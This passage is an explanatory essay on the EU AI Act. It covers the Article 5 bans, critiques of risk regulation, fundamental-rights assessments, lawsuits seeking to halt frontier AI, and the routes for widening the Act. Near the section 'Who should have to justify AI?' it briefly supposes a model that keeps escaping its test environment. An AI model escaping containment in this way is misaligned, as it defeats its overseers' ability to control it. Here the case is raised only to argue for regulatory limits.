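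Some of the bans concern products that already exist. Clearview AI, an American company, built a database of billions of faces from the internet and offered it to police forces. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands had fined it more than €90 million in total before the AI Act's ban began. The ban adds a clearer rule but may change little, because Clearview has no office in the EU and disputes that EU law applies to it.

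The Commission's review of incidents suggests that other banned practices do occur. About a fifth of the 3,791 AI incidents in an OECD database either fell under Article 5 or were similar enough to need a closer look. They included real-time biometric identification and emotion recognition at work. But the database relies heavily on media reports from around the world, so it cannot show how common these practices are in Europe.

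The ban on social scoring, by contrast, mainly stops governments and companies from starting the practice, because no EU country was running a general score of its citizens when legislators banned it. That has some value, since it is much easier to forbid such a system before thousands of officials depend on it. Nobody can count the products that companies decided not to build because of Article 5, so a lack of fines does not prove that the bans have no effect.

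The image bans are the best test so far because they target an existing and popular product. People around the world have downloaded pornographic deepfake apps hundreds of millions of times, according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On the day the bans took effect, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible, according to a German think tank cited by UA.News. That same day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep such apps off their services, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. It used the Digital Services Act because an app store that only distributes another company's app is not the app's provider. Such requests can lead to formal investigations, but Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* notes that they do not mean a company has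 broken the law.

Legal scholar Philipp Hacker told Entrevue that the ban should at least make large companies think harder about safeguards. That seems realistic for a company like X, which has European users, advertisers and revenue to lose. An anonymous website abroad has much less to fear from a fine, so the authorities will probably have more success getting search engines, app stores and payment companies to cut it off.

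## Should regulation ask whether an AI system should exist at all?

EU legislators banned some uses of AI in Article 5 because they considered them wrong even if the software works well. For high-risk systems, they mostly asked how to make the technology acceptable. Some legal scholars criticize this approach because it doesn't require anyone to ask first whether the technology is worth having.

### What risk regulation takes for granted

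The fullest version of this criticism comes from the American law professor Margot Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023). Kaminski compared the 2021 draft of the AI Act with the EU's data protection law and several American proposals, and found that lawmakers were converging on risk regulation. They let people use a technology, try to measure and reduce its risks, and accept the rest in return for its benefits. Kaminski argues that this method brings "policy baggage" from the fields where it developed, such as environmental law. The argument has four main premises:

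1. Lawmakers who choose risk regulation usually assume that people will adopt the technology despite its harms.
2. They therefore concentrate on repairing the technology and rarely consider leaving it unused.
3. The method works best for harms that somebody can count, so harms to dignity or autonomy get less attention.
4. Experts who turn a political question into a measurement make a political choice that looks technical.

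If these premises are right, choosing risk regulation is already a decision in favour of AI, though lawmakers seldom defend it as one.

Kaminski calls the habit of repairing technology "techno-correctionist". The term comes from Jessica Eaglin's *When Critical Race Theory Enters the Law & Technology Frame* (2021), which uses it to criticise legal scholars. Eaglin's main example is software that predicts whether a convicted person will reoffend, which some American judges use in sentencing. Scholars have argued at length about whether the software is transparent, whether it treats Black and white defendants equally, and how to present its scores so that judges follow them. Much of this work assumes that better predictions are a good answer to mass imprisonment. Eaglin would also ask which laws and policies created the demand for the software.

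Asking whether an AI system should exist need not lead to a ban. In *Racializing Algorithms*, Eaglin (2023) rejects the idea that the only options are tinkering with algorithms and abolishing them.

An older example shows how a political choice can look technical. American regulators had to turn the results of animal studies into safe limits for people, and chose to divide them by 100. If rats tolerate 50 milligrams of a chemical per kilogram of body weight, the limit for people is 0.5 milligrams. Dividing by ten would have allowed 5. The studies could not determine which number to use, because that depended on how cautious the regulators wanted to be.

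Fairness in AI raises the same problem. Suppose 800 of 1,000 pupils who grew up speaking their school's language write well enough to pass an exam, and 600 of 1,000 recent immigrants do. An exam-marking tool that makes no mistakes will pass 80% of the first group and 60% of the second. If its developer defines fairness as equal pass rates and aims for 70%, the tool must fail 100 pupils in the first group who deserve to pass and pass 100 in the second who do not. Some people would call that unfair and others would see it as a partial remedy for unequal schooling, but the engineer who picks the measure decides for every school that buys the tool.

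### Acceptable risk in Article 9

Kaminski was criticising a draft of the Act. In the final Act, Article 9(5) requires a provider to reduce the risks of a high-risk system until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable" (quoted from Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended text). A provider of automated marking, for example, does not have to show that schools need it or that it is better than marking by teachers.

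Article 9 still bars a company from selling a product whose risk it cannot reduce to an acceptable level. Kaminski's first premise would therefore be too strong if it meant that risk regulation never keeps a product off the market.

But Article 9(3) limits the assessment to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by giving users technical information. Suppose the exam-marking tool gives dyslexic pupils lower marks than they deserve. The company can fix this with better training data, so the risk counts. Pupils might also start writing in whatever style the software marks highly, and teachers might know less about their pupils because they no longer read the essays. These effects come from automating the marking, and a redesign would do little to prevent them. They may be the best reasons not to use the tool, but Article 9(3) lets the company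 leave them out of the assessment.

A reasonable defence of this limit is that a manufacturer has little control over how a school teaches, so it makes more sense to put such questions to the school. That defence only works if the school is then required to answer them.

Kaminski's point about the difficulty of measuring some harms still holds up well. The draft required companies to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen beforehand, and Kaminski asked how anyone could do this for privacy, dignity or autonomy. Article 9(8) of the final Act keeps the requirement almost unchanged. The company could allow at most 2% of marks to be wrong by more than one grade, but it has no similar threshold for a pupil's feeling that nobody has read her work.

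Despite these criticisms, Kaminski does not reject risk regulation, which "may be a good-enough fit" for AI in many ways. Some versions are much stricter, such as the American laws that ban new medicines and nuclear reactors until a regulator approves them. Kaminski criticizes the lighter version that lawmakers have chosen for AI and, in a short summary published by Lawfare, *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, urges them to rely less narrowly on impact assessments.

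### Four different questions

Asking whether an AI system should exist can mean at least four things:

- Does the system work?
- Is it necessary, or would something less harmful do the job?
- Is its purpose legitimate?
- May anyone build this kind of AI at all?

A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. Facial recognition can take attendance in a classroom accurately, but it is unnecessary because a teacher can call out the names. Software that finds a government's peaceful critics might work perfectly and be the only way to find them, but its purpose is wrong. A model that designs viruses for vaccine research could pass all three tests and still be too dangerous to build.

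### AI that cannot work

*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma, 2024) uses the term "impossible AI" for systems whose makers claim they can do something no AI could do. A task may be impossible because the thing to be detected does not exist. Software cannot find "criminality" in a face, for instance, because criminality is not a human trait. Sexual orientation does exist, but Sharma argues that facial features cannot reveal it. Companies sell such products anyway. The Israeli firm Faception claims to recognise terrorists by their faces, and in 2018 the EU began using a system at its border that was supposed to detect lies from travellers' tiny facial movements.

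Better engineering does not solve this kind of problem. Suppose an employer wants to know which of its 1,100 staff are angry. A hundred of them are, and 30 of those are scowling. Another 50 people who are not angry are scowling because they are concentrating or have the sun in their eyes. Software that recognises every scowl and treats it as anger will report 80 angry people, of whom only 30 are angry, and will miss the other 70 who are. A sharper camera would not reduce these errors, because the software already detects every scowl and the errors come from treating scowls as anger.

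Sharma therefore advises campaigners to ask whether a system can work before they discuss its bias. Researchers who try to make an emotion recognition system equally accurate for old and young people have already accepted that it can recognise emotions. Campaigners can also accidentally help the seller by warning that a camera will detect what everyone is feeling.

This approach had some success in Brussels. The 2021 draft mainly required companies to tell people when they were using emotion recognition on them. A coalition of civil-society groups argued that the technology was pseudoscience, and the final Act bans it at work and in education. Recital 44 mentions serious concerns about its scientific basis. But the Act classes the same technology as high-risk at border crossings, where the science is no better, and so treats it as something a company can improve.

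The argument has limits, because people disagree about what is impossible. Sharma takes examples from other researchers, admits that they may be contentious, and does not necessarily want to ban them all. Software that predicts where burglaries will happen is a doubtful example of an impossible task, since burglaries are real and often cluster. Its critics have better evidence that it is biased or useless in practice than that it could never work. An objection based only on failure also no longer applies once a product works. London's live facial recognition rarely flags the wrong person, and its opponents object for other reasons.

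### What Article 27 leaves out

From December 2027, a public school that wants to use the exam-marking tool will have to assess its impact on fundamental rights first. Article 27 puts the same duty on other public bodies, on private companies that provide public services, and on companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The school must describe:

- how it will use the tool;
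- for how long and how often;
- which groups of people the tool is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to those people;
- how staff will oversee the tool;
- what the school will do if something goes wrong.

The school does not have to explain why it wants the tool or whether it considered alternatives. It sends the results of its assessment to the market surveillance authority but does not need permission to use the tool. The risks it identifies might include the effects on teaching that the provider could ignore under Article 9(3), but the school would only have to plan for them.

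According to Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, the European Parliament secured this assessment in negotiations over a Commission proposal that did too little for fundamental rights. Parliament's version would have barred an organisation from using a system if it could not find a way to reduce the risks it had identified. The final text has no such rule.

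Mantelero's account of the Act as a whole supports Kaminski's first premise. The legislators chose a standard of "acceptable" risk and tolerated some harm to individuals and society in return for the future benefits of investment. Mantelero finds this unsurprising in a first law on a new technology and compares it to regulation at the start of the industrial revolution.

### Data protection, medicines and chemicals

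Other EU laws go further. Under the GDPR, an organisation may collect personal data only for a specified and legitimate purpose, and only as much as it needs. If its plan is likely to be high-risk, it must first assess whether the plan is necessary and proportionate.

In 2019 the Swedish data protection authority fined a local council 200,000 kronor because a school had used facial recognition to record the attendance of 22 pupils during a three-week trial. The authority objected that the school could have taken attendance in a less intrusive way, which would be true even if the software made no mistakes.

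The GDPR will often make up for the gap in Article 27, because most systems that need the rights assessment also process personal data. The AI Omnibus lets an organisation copy relevant parts of its data protection assessment into the rights assessment. But whether a system is needed depends on how the organisation describes its purpose. A school that wants to mark 500 essays overnight probably needs software, but teachers may be enough if it wants them marked fairly by the end of the month.

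Medicines have to pass a much stricter test of whether they work. A company may not sell a new drug in the EU until it has shown that the drug is effective and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The company does not have to show that patients need the drug, so a regulator can approve a tenth painkiller that is no better than the other nine. Norway used to reject medicines it saw no medical need for, but dropped that test in the 1990s when it adopted the EU's rules. EU law mostly avoids moral questions about a drug's purpose, and leaves member states free to ban contraceptives or abortion drugs.

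The strictest test of necessity is in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. A company needs authorisation for each use of certain very dangerous substances. If it cannot adequately control the risk, the Commission may allow the use only if the social and economic benefits outweigh the risk and there is no suitable alternative. In 2019 the EU's General Court annulled an authorisation for two lead-based pigments, used in products such as road markings, because the Commission had not properly established that there were no suitable alternatives.

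| Rules | Does it work? | Is it necessary? | Is the purpose legitimate? | May anyone make this kind of thing? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 9 | Partly, through testing | Not considered | Not considered | Not considered |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Not considered | Not considered | Not considered | Not considered |
| Data protection law | Partly, because data must be accurate | Yes, for the use of personal data | Yes | Not considered |
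| Medicines approval | Yes | Not considered | Mostly left to member states | Not considered |
| Chemicals authorisation | Partly | Yes, if the company cannot adequately control the risk | Partly, when weighing the benefits | A separate procedure can ban a substance |

Copying REACH for every high-risk AI system would be hard, because the Commission can spend years on a single chemical, whereas thousands of companies will sell AI systems and update them every few months. A narrower version looks more practical. Legislators could add two questions to Article 27, on why the organisation needs AI and which alternatives it rejected. A school could answer them in a page or two, and an authority or a journalist could then challenge the answers.

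Outright bans on making something are rarer. The EU Charter prohibits the reproductive cloning of human beings, and an international treaty bans the development of biological weapons, with no exception in either for a safe version. The AI Act has almost no bans of this kind, because its bans mostly concern selling and using AI. The EU even says in the recitals on the new bans on sexual images that these bans should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate or manipulate images.

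### The case for refusal

Some professions refuse certain kinds of work. In 2020, after a campaign that began in 2003, the American Institute of Architects banned its members from designing execution chambers and cells for prolonged solitary confinement. Prospect's *Want to stop harmful tech?* (2023) uses this case to argue that people who work on AI should sometimes refuse work too.

The obvious reply is that somebody else will do the job, perhaps with less concern for the people affected. An architect who refuses to design a solitary confinement cell might leave the work to one who makes the cell smaller and darker. Supporters of refusal answer that designing a slightly better cell helps to keep the practice going, and that the effort could go into reducing the use of solitary confinement.

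Chelsea Barabas, then a doctoral student at MIT, faced this choice with a team that wanted to improve software for bail decisions. Community organisers persuaded Barabas that even a fairer version would support an unjust system. The team instead built a tool that estimated the risk that a judge would unlawfully deprive someone of their liberty.

This kind of refusal is most convincing when the system's purpose is wrong. If solitary confinement is torture, no design makes it acceptable, and the same is true of software that helps a government find peaceful critics. Refusal is less convincing when the institution will make the decision anyway and a better tool would make it less harmful. A defendant who will spend tonight in jail because of a biased bail algorithm has a strong interest in getting it fixed. Opposing systems and fixing them can go on at once, but a team has to choose where to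 spend its time.

### Calls to stop building more capable AI

Other people want to halt the development of the most capable AI, whatever its purpose. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at almost all intellectual tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that such AI could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Signatories ranged from the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

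Under the condition about public support, the ban would stay in place until the public wanted superintelligence, even if every scientist agreed that it was safe. This avoids the problem in Kaminski's fourth premise, because experts could not decide the matter by themselves.

On 12 November 2026 four non-profit groups took a different route and sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, the groups argue in their complaint that "no other industry is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable. They rely on California's unfair competition law, section 17200 of the state's Business and Professions Code. They say the companies are endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems, and that the groups have had to divert resources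 from other work to deal with the danger.

Athrappully (2026) reports in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* that the groups want an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best. Products already on sale could stay on the market, and Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* notes that nothing changes for users for now.

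American states have asked for less in two sets of lawsuits. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until they had more safeguards. Eight other states want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

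| Who is asking | What they want to stop | When it could resume |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Florida | New OpenAI models | Once there is outside oversight |
| Eight other states | Self-improving OpenAI models | Once OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned |
| Four non-profit groups | Models above each company's present level | No condition reported |
| October 2025 statement | Superintelligence | After scientific agreement and public support |

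The non-profit groups' request would be the hardest to apply. "More capable" has no single measure, so a judge would have to decide what to do about a new model that writes better code but gives worse medical advice. The order would bind only five companies, and each would have a different limit. A competitor in China or a new American company could keep building more capable models, perhaps with less attention to safety. A law or treaty that covered everyone would avoid this problem, but it would take much longer.

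A halt also prevents harm only while it lasts. Companies and governments might build the technology more safely afterward if they used the time to develop better tests. Otherwise, they would face the same choice later, when better chips would be available.

### Innovation without permission

The American policy analyst Adam Thierer makes the opposite case in Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022). He thinks people should generally be free to try new technology without asking permission first, and lawmakers should assume an innovation is harmless until someone shows otherwise.

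The first reason is that blocking a useful product deprives people of its benefits. Those people will probably never know what they missed, while a regulator who approves a dangerous product may have to face its victims. Thierer also argues that engineers learn from failure, so a law that prevents early mistakes also prevents the improvements that would have followed. Nobody can foresee every harm, so a list of dangers drawn up in advance will include some that never happen and miss others that do.

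Thierer prefers to deal with harm after it happens, through lawsuits, recalls and consumer protection law. Kaminski partly agrees, because court cases show regulators where their rules are failing. But lawsuits are a weak substitute for regulation in Europe. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, cover software that causes injury or property damage. They do not cover discrimination by a hiring tool, and in 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI.

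Thierer accepts strict controls when harm is, for example, highly probable, irreversible or catastrophic. Autonomous weapons meet that standard in Thierer's view, and some police profiling may too. The disagreement with people who want to ban superintelligence is partly about evidence. They see a catastrophic and irreversible danger, while Thierer wants critics to prove the risk and weigh it against the benefits first. That demand is sensible for a hiring tool, but waiting for proof is riskier with superintelligence, because the first clear proof of the danger might be a catastrophe.

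### When waiting costs lives

The value of asking permission depends a lot on how quickly people notice mistakes. Suppose hospitals want to use ten new AI tools that look for cancer in scans. Nine would each save 100 lives a year. The tenth has a hidden fault and would cause 2,000 deaths a year. An authority could find the fault, but checking all ten would take a year.

Waiting leads to 900 deaths, because patients go without the nine good tools for a year. Without the wait, the faulty tool would kill 2,000 people if hospitals took a year to notice the fault by themselves, so waiting would be much better. It would kill about 170 if they noticed within a month, and waiting would then be much worse. The two approaches lead to about the same number of deaths if hospitals take five and a half months to notice.

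Thierer's argument is therefore strong for a photo editor or a navigation app, whose users notice mistakes quickly and can switch to something else. It is weaker for a tool that ranks job applicants, because those it wrongly rejects usually get only a rejection email and can't see the mistake, and it is weakest for harm that nobody can undo.

### The right to run a business

EU law also gives companies an argument against bans. The freedom to conduct a business is itself a fundamental right under Article 16 of the Charter. The Charter also protects scientific research. Legislators may limit both, but only for a legitimate aim and no further than necessary.

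That leaves plenty of room for bans. In 2004 the Court of Justice upheld an EU ban on selling snus, a moist tobacco placed under the lip, even though it restricted manufacturers' freedom to trade. In a 2002 ruling on diet drugs that Kaminski cites, another EU court said that the precautionary principle puts health, safety and the environment before economic interests. But the drug companies won that case, so invoking precaution is not enough to justify a restriction.

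A ban on emotion-recognition systems in schools is easy to defend on this basis, because it is narrow and the science behind the systems is poor. A ban on all models above a certain capability would be much harder to defend, because it would also stop useful products and research. A court would ask whether compulsory safety tests could achieve the same aim, and legislators would need good evidence that the tests could not.

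### Who should have to justify AI?

Requiring every AI system to pass a test of necessity would be a mistake. Nobody needs a chess computer or an app that turns photographs into cartoons, but officials should not decide which pleasures people may have. The test also makes little sense for a general-purpose model. The company that releases it cannot know whether a customer will use it to translate poetry or process insurance claims, so there is no single purpose to compare with an alternative.

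The case is different when an organisation uses AI on people who cannot refuse it. A pupil cannot choose who marks the exam, and an unemployed man cannot take his benefit claim to a competing welfare office. He also gets none of the savings if the office buys the software to cut costs. It is fair to expect the office to explain why it needs AI, and the GDPR already requires something similar when personal data are involved.

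Asking about benefits might even help some companies. Fourie (2025) points out in *Deciding How to Respond* that the Act has no general way to weigh a system's benefits to society against its risks. The Commission must, however, consider benefits when it changes the list of high-risk uses. If a welfare office had to explain why it uses a system, it could show, for example, that the software gets money to disabled people three weeks sooner. Fourie wants policymakers to settle such questions through structured public debate, because no technical method can determine how to weigh faster payments against wrongly rejected claims.

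For the most capable models, regulators should consider what a model could do in anyone's hands, or without anyone's control. The case for refusing to allow a model is strongest when a specific ability would be catastrophic and safeguards have failed in tests. Most people would accept that a company should not finish training a model that keeps escaping from its test environment. Justifying a ban on all models more capable than today's also requires arguing that nobody can tell in advance which new abilities will be dangerous. The weaknesses in current testing partly support that argument, but they also make it hard to say what evidence would justify lifting the ban.

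## Could the Act's scope be widened, and should it be?

Legislators expected AI to change faster than the law, so the AI Act provides several ways to update it. The Commission can make some changes itself unless Parliament or the member states object, while others need a new vote by both. In general, the easier a change is to make, the less it can widen the range of harms the Act covers.

Suppose a member of the European Parliament wants to add "AI systems intended to perform substantially all the tasks of an occupation" to the high-risk list. The entry would cover the agents that replaced customer service staff at the furniture retailer, and software sold as a substitute for legal translators. Its aim would be to make somebody consider what will happen to the workers before such products spread.

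### Adding a use to Annex III

Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to Annex III through a delegated act. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, or six if either asks for more time. The AI Omnibus did not change Article 7, and Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended text lists two conditions for adding a use. The system's intended use must fall within one of the eight areas already in Annex III, and the system must pose at least as great a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights as the uses already listed.

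The proposed entry fails the first condition for most occupations. The retailer's agents, for example, handle refunds, which fall outside the eight areas. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, the Commission's draft guidelines give the employment area a broad meaning, but every use listed there involves AI that makes decisions about workers. Exam markers and benefits officers work within the eight areas, but AI that does their jobs is mostly high-risk already because of its effect on pupils and claimants.

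The entry would also have difficulty meeting the second condition, because the Charter does not guarantee anyone a job. Article 7 gives the Commission eleven criteria for comparing risks, and some would help, such as the number of people affected and any imbalance of power. But the Commission can use these criteria only to judge risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, not other kinds of harm.

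Even if the entry passed, it would impose the wrong duties. The maker of the retailer's agents would take on the usual high-risk duties, such as checking for bias, but would not have to estimate how many jobs the agents would replace. To require such an estimate, legislators would have to write a new duty as well as a new entry.

It is also unclear whether the Commission can use Article 7 yet. The AI Omnibus postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 7 until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, but Article 97, on delegated acts, gives the Commission the power for five years from August 2024. This matters little in practice, because anything added earlier would trigger no duties before December 2027.

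The Commission can also enlarge the high-risk class without changing the list. Article 6(7) requires it to delete any of the filter's four conditions if there is concrete and reliable evidence that the condition weakens protection. This would bring some exempt systems back into the class, but only those whose use is already on the list.

### Reviews that can only recommend

The European Commission's *Article 112* page sets out the reviews the Commission must carry out. Every year it must assess whether to change the list of bans or the uses in Annex III. By 2 August 2028 it must consider whether Annex III needs new areas, and by 2 August 2029 it must review the whole Act. The proposed entry would suit the 2028 review, but a review does not change the Act by itself. Its most useful result would be a proposal for new legislation, which the Commission can also make earlier.

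According to the first yearly report, from May 2026, most member states at a meeting on the subject saw no need for new bans, and many saw no need to amend Annex III. They said it was too early to judge rules that had barely begun to apply.

The European Commission received 547 responses to a public consultation in 2025. Around 20% of respondents, or about 110, suggested new or broader high-risk uses or raised the question of new areas. The Commission counted the others as satisfied with the current list of high-risk uses, including those who gave no answer, so the consultation probably understates the demand for change.

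The Commission's method also makes some harms hard to see, because it looked for gaps partly by examining reports of AI incidents. A newspaper may report a chatbot's dangerous advice and the case may enter a database, but there is no incident to record when thousands of companies quietly stop replacing people who leave. The Commission plans to examine how the AI Act works together with other EU laws, but only in addressing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The review that seems best placed to find a gap between labour law and the AI Act could therefore miss it.

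### Changing the rules for models

Under Article 51(3), the Commission must adjust the compute threshold for models with systemic risk when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let developers build equally capable models with less computing, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because large training runs become cheaper and a larger number of ordinary models cross the threshold. If the Commission raised it from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, the 405-billion-parameter model used as an example earlier would no longer be presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

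The Commission can also add benchmarks. It could treat the ability to do most of an occupation's work as a sign that a model has high-impact capabilities. That would help identify which companies must assess systemic risks, but it would not require them to assess job losses.

The AI Office could invite experts to draft a new version of the Code of Practice that makes mass job loss a fifth compulsory risk. Mass job loss fits the Act's definition of systemic risk better than many other harms do, because it could depend on advanced capabilities, would plainly affect the EU market, and could spread through every product built on a model. But companies could refuse to sign the Code or leave it, and model providers know little about their customers' staffing plans. The AI Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act. Such approval might have given a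 revised version more legal weight.

### Writing a new law

Parliament and the Council can widen the Act as far as the EU treaties allow, but only the Commission can formally propose the amendment. Parliament can ask for a proposal, but the Commission can decline. In the Council, at least 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, must then support the amendment.

A duty to protect jobs would also raise a problem with the Act's legal basis. The Act rests mainly on Article 114, the treaty's internal-market power, which does not cover provisions on "the rights and interests of employed persons". The Act already contains a small duty to inform workers, so a minor addition might survive a legal challenge, but major rules on replacing workers would probably need to be based on the treaty's social policy chapter. Under that chapter, a qualified majority can set minimum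 rules on informing and consulting workers, but rules protecting workers who lose their jobs need unanimity, so a single government could block them.

| Route | Who controls it | What happens to the whole-occupation entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New use in Annex III | The Commission, subject to a veto by Parliament or the Council | Fails for most occupations |
| Article 112 review | The Commission | Can be considered, but the review has no legal effect |
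| New threshold or benchmark for models | The Commission, subject to the same veto | Could bring more models under the rules, without a duty to assess job losses |
| Revised Code of Practice | The AI Office, the drafters and the companies that sign | Could require model providers to assess job losses, but only voluntarily |
| Amendment or separate law | The Commission proposes; Parliament and the Council decide | Can pass, with the right legal basis and enough votes |

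How quickly the Act could be widened depends on how controversial the change is. The AI Omnibus took less than eight months from proposal to signature, while the original Act took more than three years. If the Commission proposed adding a new area to the Act alongside its report in August 2028, the law could be ready in spring 2029 at the Omnibus's pace, or in autumn 2031 at the original Act's. The slower timetable would leave the decision to the Parliament elected in 2029.

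### Tenants, debtors and AI companions

Many recent proposals would widen the Act without giving it a new purpose. Some respondents to the European Commission's consultation wanted the Act to cover AI that screens tenants, decides who can get a phone or electricity contract, prices car and home insurance, or collects debts. Others were worried about AI companions and chatbots that offer emotional support.

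Tenant screening is a good candidate for the Act's high-risk list. Suppose a nurse applies for a loan and a flat on the same day, and both the bank and the letting agency use AI to predict whether she will miss payments. The bank's tool is high-risk, so its maker will have to check it for bias and provide for human oversight. The agency's tool may not have to meet these requirements, although being refused the flat could hurt her more than being refused the loan. Annex III already has an area for essential private services, so the Commission could probably add tenant screening under Article 7.

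AI companions are harder to add. The Commission says most self-help chatbots do not match any listed use, though software that treats an illness falls under medical device law, and the Act's bans may cover the most manipulative products. A companion that makes a lonely teenager more isolated might fit none of the eight areas. Covering it would then require adding a new area, which takes a new law.

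The Commission has chosen to monitor these products and collect evidence first. That is sensible when a harm is minor or easy to reverse, but less so for tenant screening, because rejected tenants seldom know that software was involved and so are unlikely to provide the evidence the Commission is waiting for.

Other proposals from 2025 and 2026 go further. Researchers want the Act to cover specialised biology models, require public figures on energy use per query, and treat a risk as systemic even if older models also pose it. The Commission could achieve part of this by changing its guidelines or annexes, but only legislators can change the definition of systemic risk.

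### Is the Act already too demanding?

The law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act already regulates too much and demands too much from makers of high-risk systems. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes in the AI Omnibus "more cosmetic than real" and says that the EU has mostly given itself more time. On this view, adding uses to Annex III would extend duties that legislators should have simplified first.

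Raposo has a point about the delay, because a company that would have struggled with most of these duties in 2026 will still have to meet them in December 2027. But some of the other changes are more than "cosmetic". A company whose machine contains AI now faces a different legal regime, and makers of software that only adds convenience have clearer grounds for keeping it out of the high-risk class.

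A different objection is that legislators called the Act risk-based but did not apply that approach consistently. They drew up Annex III with little systematic evidence, and the Act seldom weighs a system's benefits against its risks, whereas EU medical device law does so explicitly. Suppose an opaque AI tool finds 95 of every 100 tumours and a tool that doctors can fully understand finds 90. Medical device law lets a manufacturer argue that finding five more tumours justifies the opacity, but it is unclear whether that argument counts under the AI Act.

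This is a fair criticism, but it doesn't necessarily favour a smaller Act. Better evidence could lead the Commission to remove harmless uses from Annex III and add harmful ones. If the Commission demands evidence only for additions, the existing uses stay on the list without having had to meet the same standard.

Weighing costs and benefits might even support adding tenant screening. As an illustration, 50 small companies might make such tools, each needing a quality management system that costs €250,000 to set up and €71,000 a year to maintain, in line with the estimates discussed earlier. If the tools screened five million applicants a year, these systems would cost about €3.20 per applicant in the first year and €0.70 in later years. Testing and documentation would add to this, and the cost per applicant would be much higher for a company with few customers. But many people would accept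 a cost of a few euros per applicant if the rules prevented unfair rejections.

### The competitiveness argument

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, has made the best-known case for restraint. In a 2024 report for the Commission, he argued that Europe was falling behind in technology. He counted about 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. Only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies were European, and nearly 30% of the billion-dollar start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad. He cited the AI Act's extra duties for models above a compute threshold as an example of precautionary regulation. In September 2025 he called for a pause in the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were better understood.

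The think tank Bruegel's *The European Union AI Act* warned in 2024 that strict rules for large models could confine small developers to models below the threshold, far from the technological frontier. A lower threshold would make this problem worse.

The competitiveness argument is a good reason to consider the cost of every new duty, but it is weak evidence that the AI Act itself does much harm to growth. Draghi also blamed expensive energy, scarce venture capital and barriers between national markets, and most of the companies in those statistics left before the Act existed. One EU rule on tenant screening could even be cheaper for companies than 27 national ones. The argument is more convincing against broad, vague additions, such as a duty on every AI developer to assess effects on "society".

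### Does one law have to cover everything?

Defenders of a narrow Act compare it to food safety law, which nobody expects to prevent unemployment in farming. They would leave dismissals to labour inspectors, markets to competition authorities and electricity use to energy regulators, because these bodies already have the expertise. Some people who want more protection also favour separate measures. Yusifli, for example, criticises the Act's product-safety approach to employment and recommends separate policies for AI at work.

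Critics of this division answer that it leaves some harms with no responsible authority. The news assistant that makes 30 million people slightly less likely to vote, for example, falls outside both the AI Act's high-risk rules and the Digital Services Act's duties for very large platforms. An electoral commission can supervise campaigns and polling stations, but it usually has no power to inspect a company's software.

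Instead of widening the AI Act, legislators could appoint an authority to look for such gaps and report them each year, without giving companies any new duties. This would cost little, but it would help only if somebody acted on the reports.

### The law that was supposed to fill a gap

The fate of the AI Liability Directive helps show whether separate laws can fill the AI Act's gaps. The Act is mostly meant to prevent harm and gives victims no general right to compensation. The Commission therefore proposed the directive in September 2022 to make it easier for them to sue.

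Suppose a credit-scoring system confuses a baker with someone who has unpaid debts. The bank refuses her a loan for a new oven, and she loses a contract worth €30,000. To win compensation under ordinary national law, she usually has to prove that somebody was at fault and that the fault caused her loss, which is hard to do without seeing how the system works. Under the proposal, a court could have ordered the companies to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. If she then proved a relevant fault, such as a failure to check the data, the court could in some circumstances have presumed that it caused the wrong score. The companies could have tried to disprove this.

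The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The new product liability rules will not help the baker, because they cover injury, property damage and lost data, but not a lost contract. She can ask for an explanation of the decision, and data protection law may give her a claim if the bank processed her data unlawfully, but she would still have to prove most of her case.

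This supports the critics, since legislators passed the AI Act while a law meant to complement it was still a proposal. But it does not show that a wider Act would have worked better. If governments would not accept the liability rules in a separate directive, they might have removed them from the AI Act too, as they did with Parliament's environmental risk assessments. The other half of the 2022 package, on defective products, did become law.

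The liability proposal also would not have addressed harms that nobody can trace to a particular fault. It would not have helped the retailer's former employees, for example, because the agents that replaced them worked as intended.

### What the AI Omnibus shows

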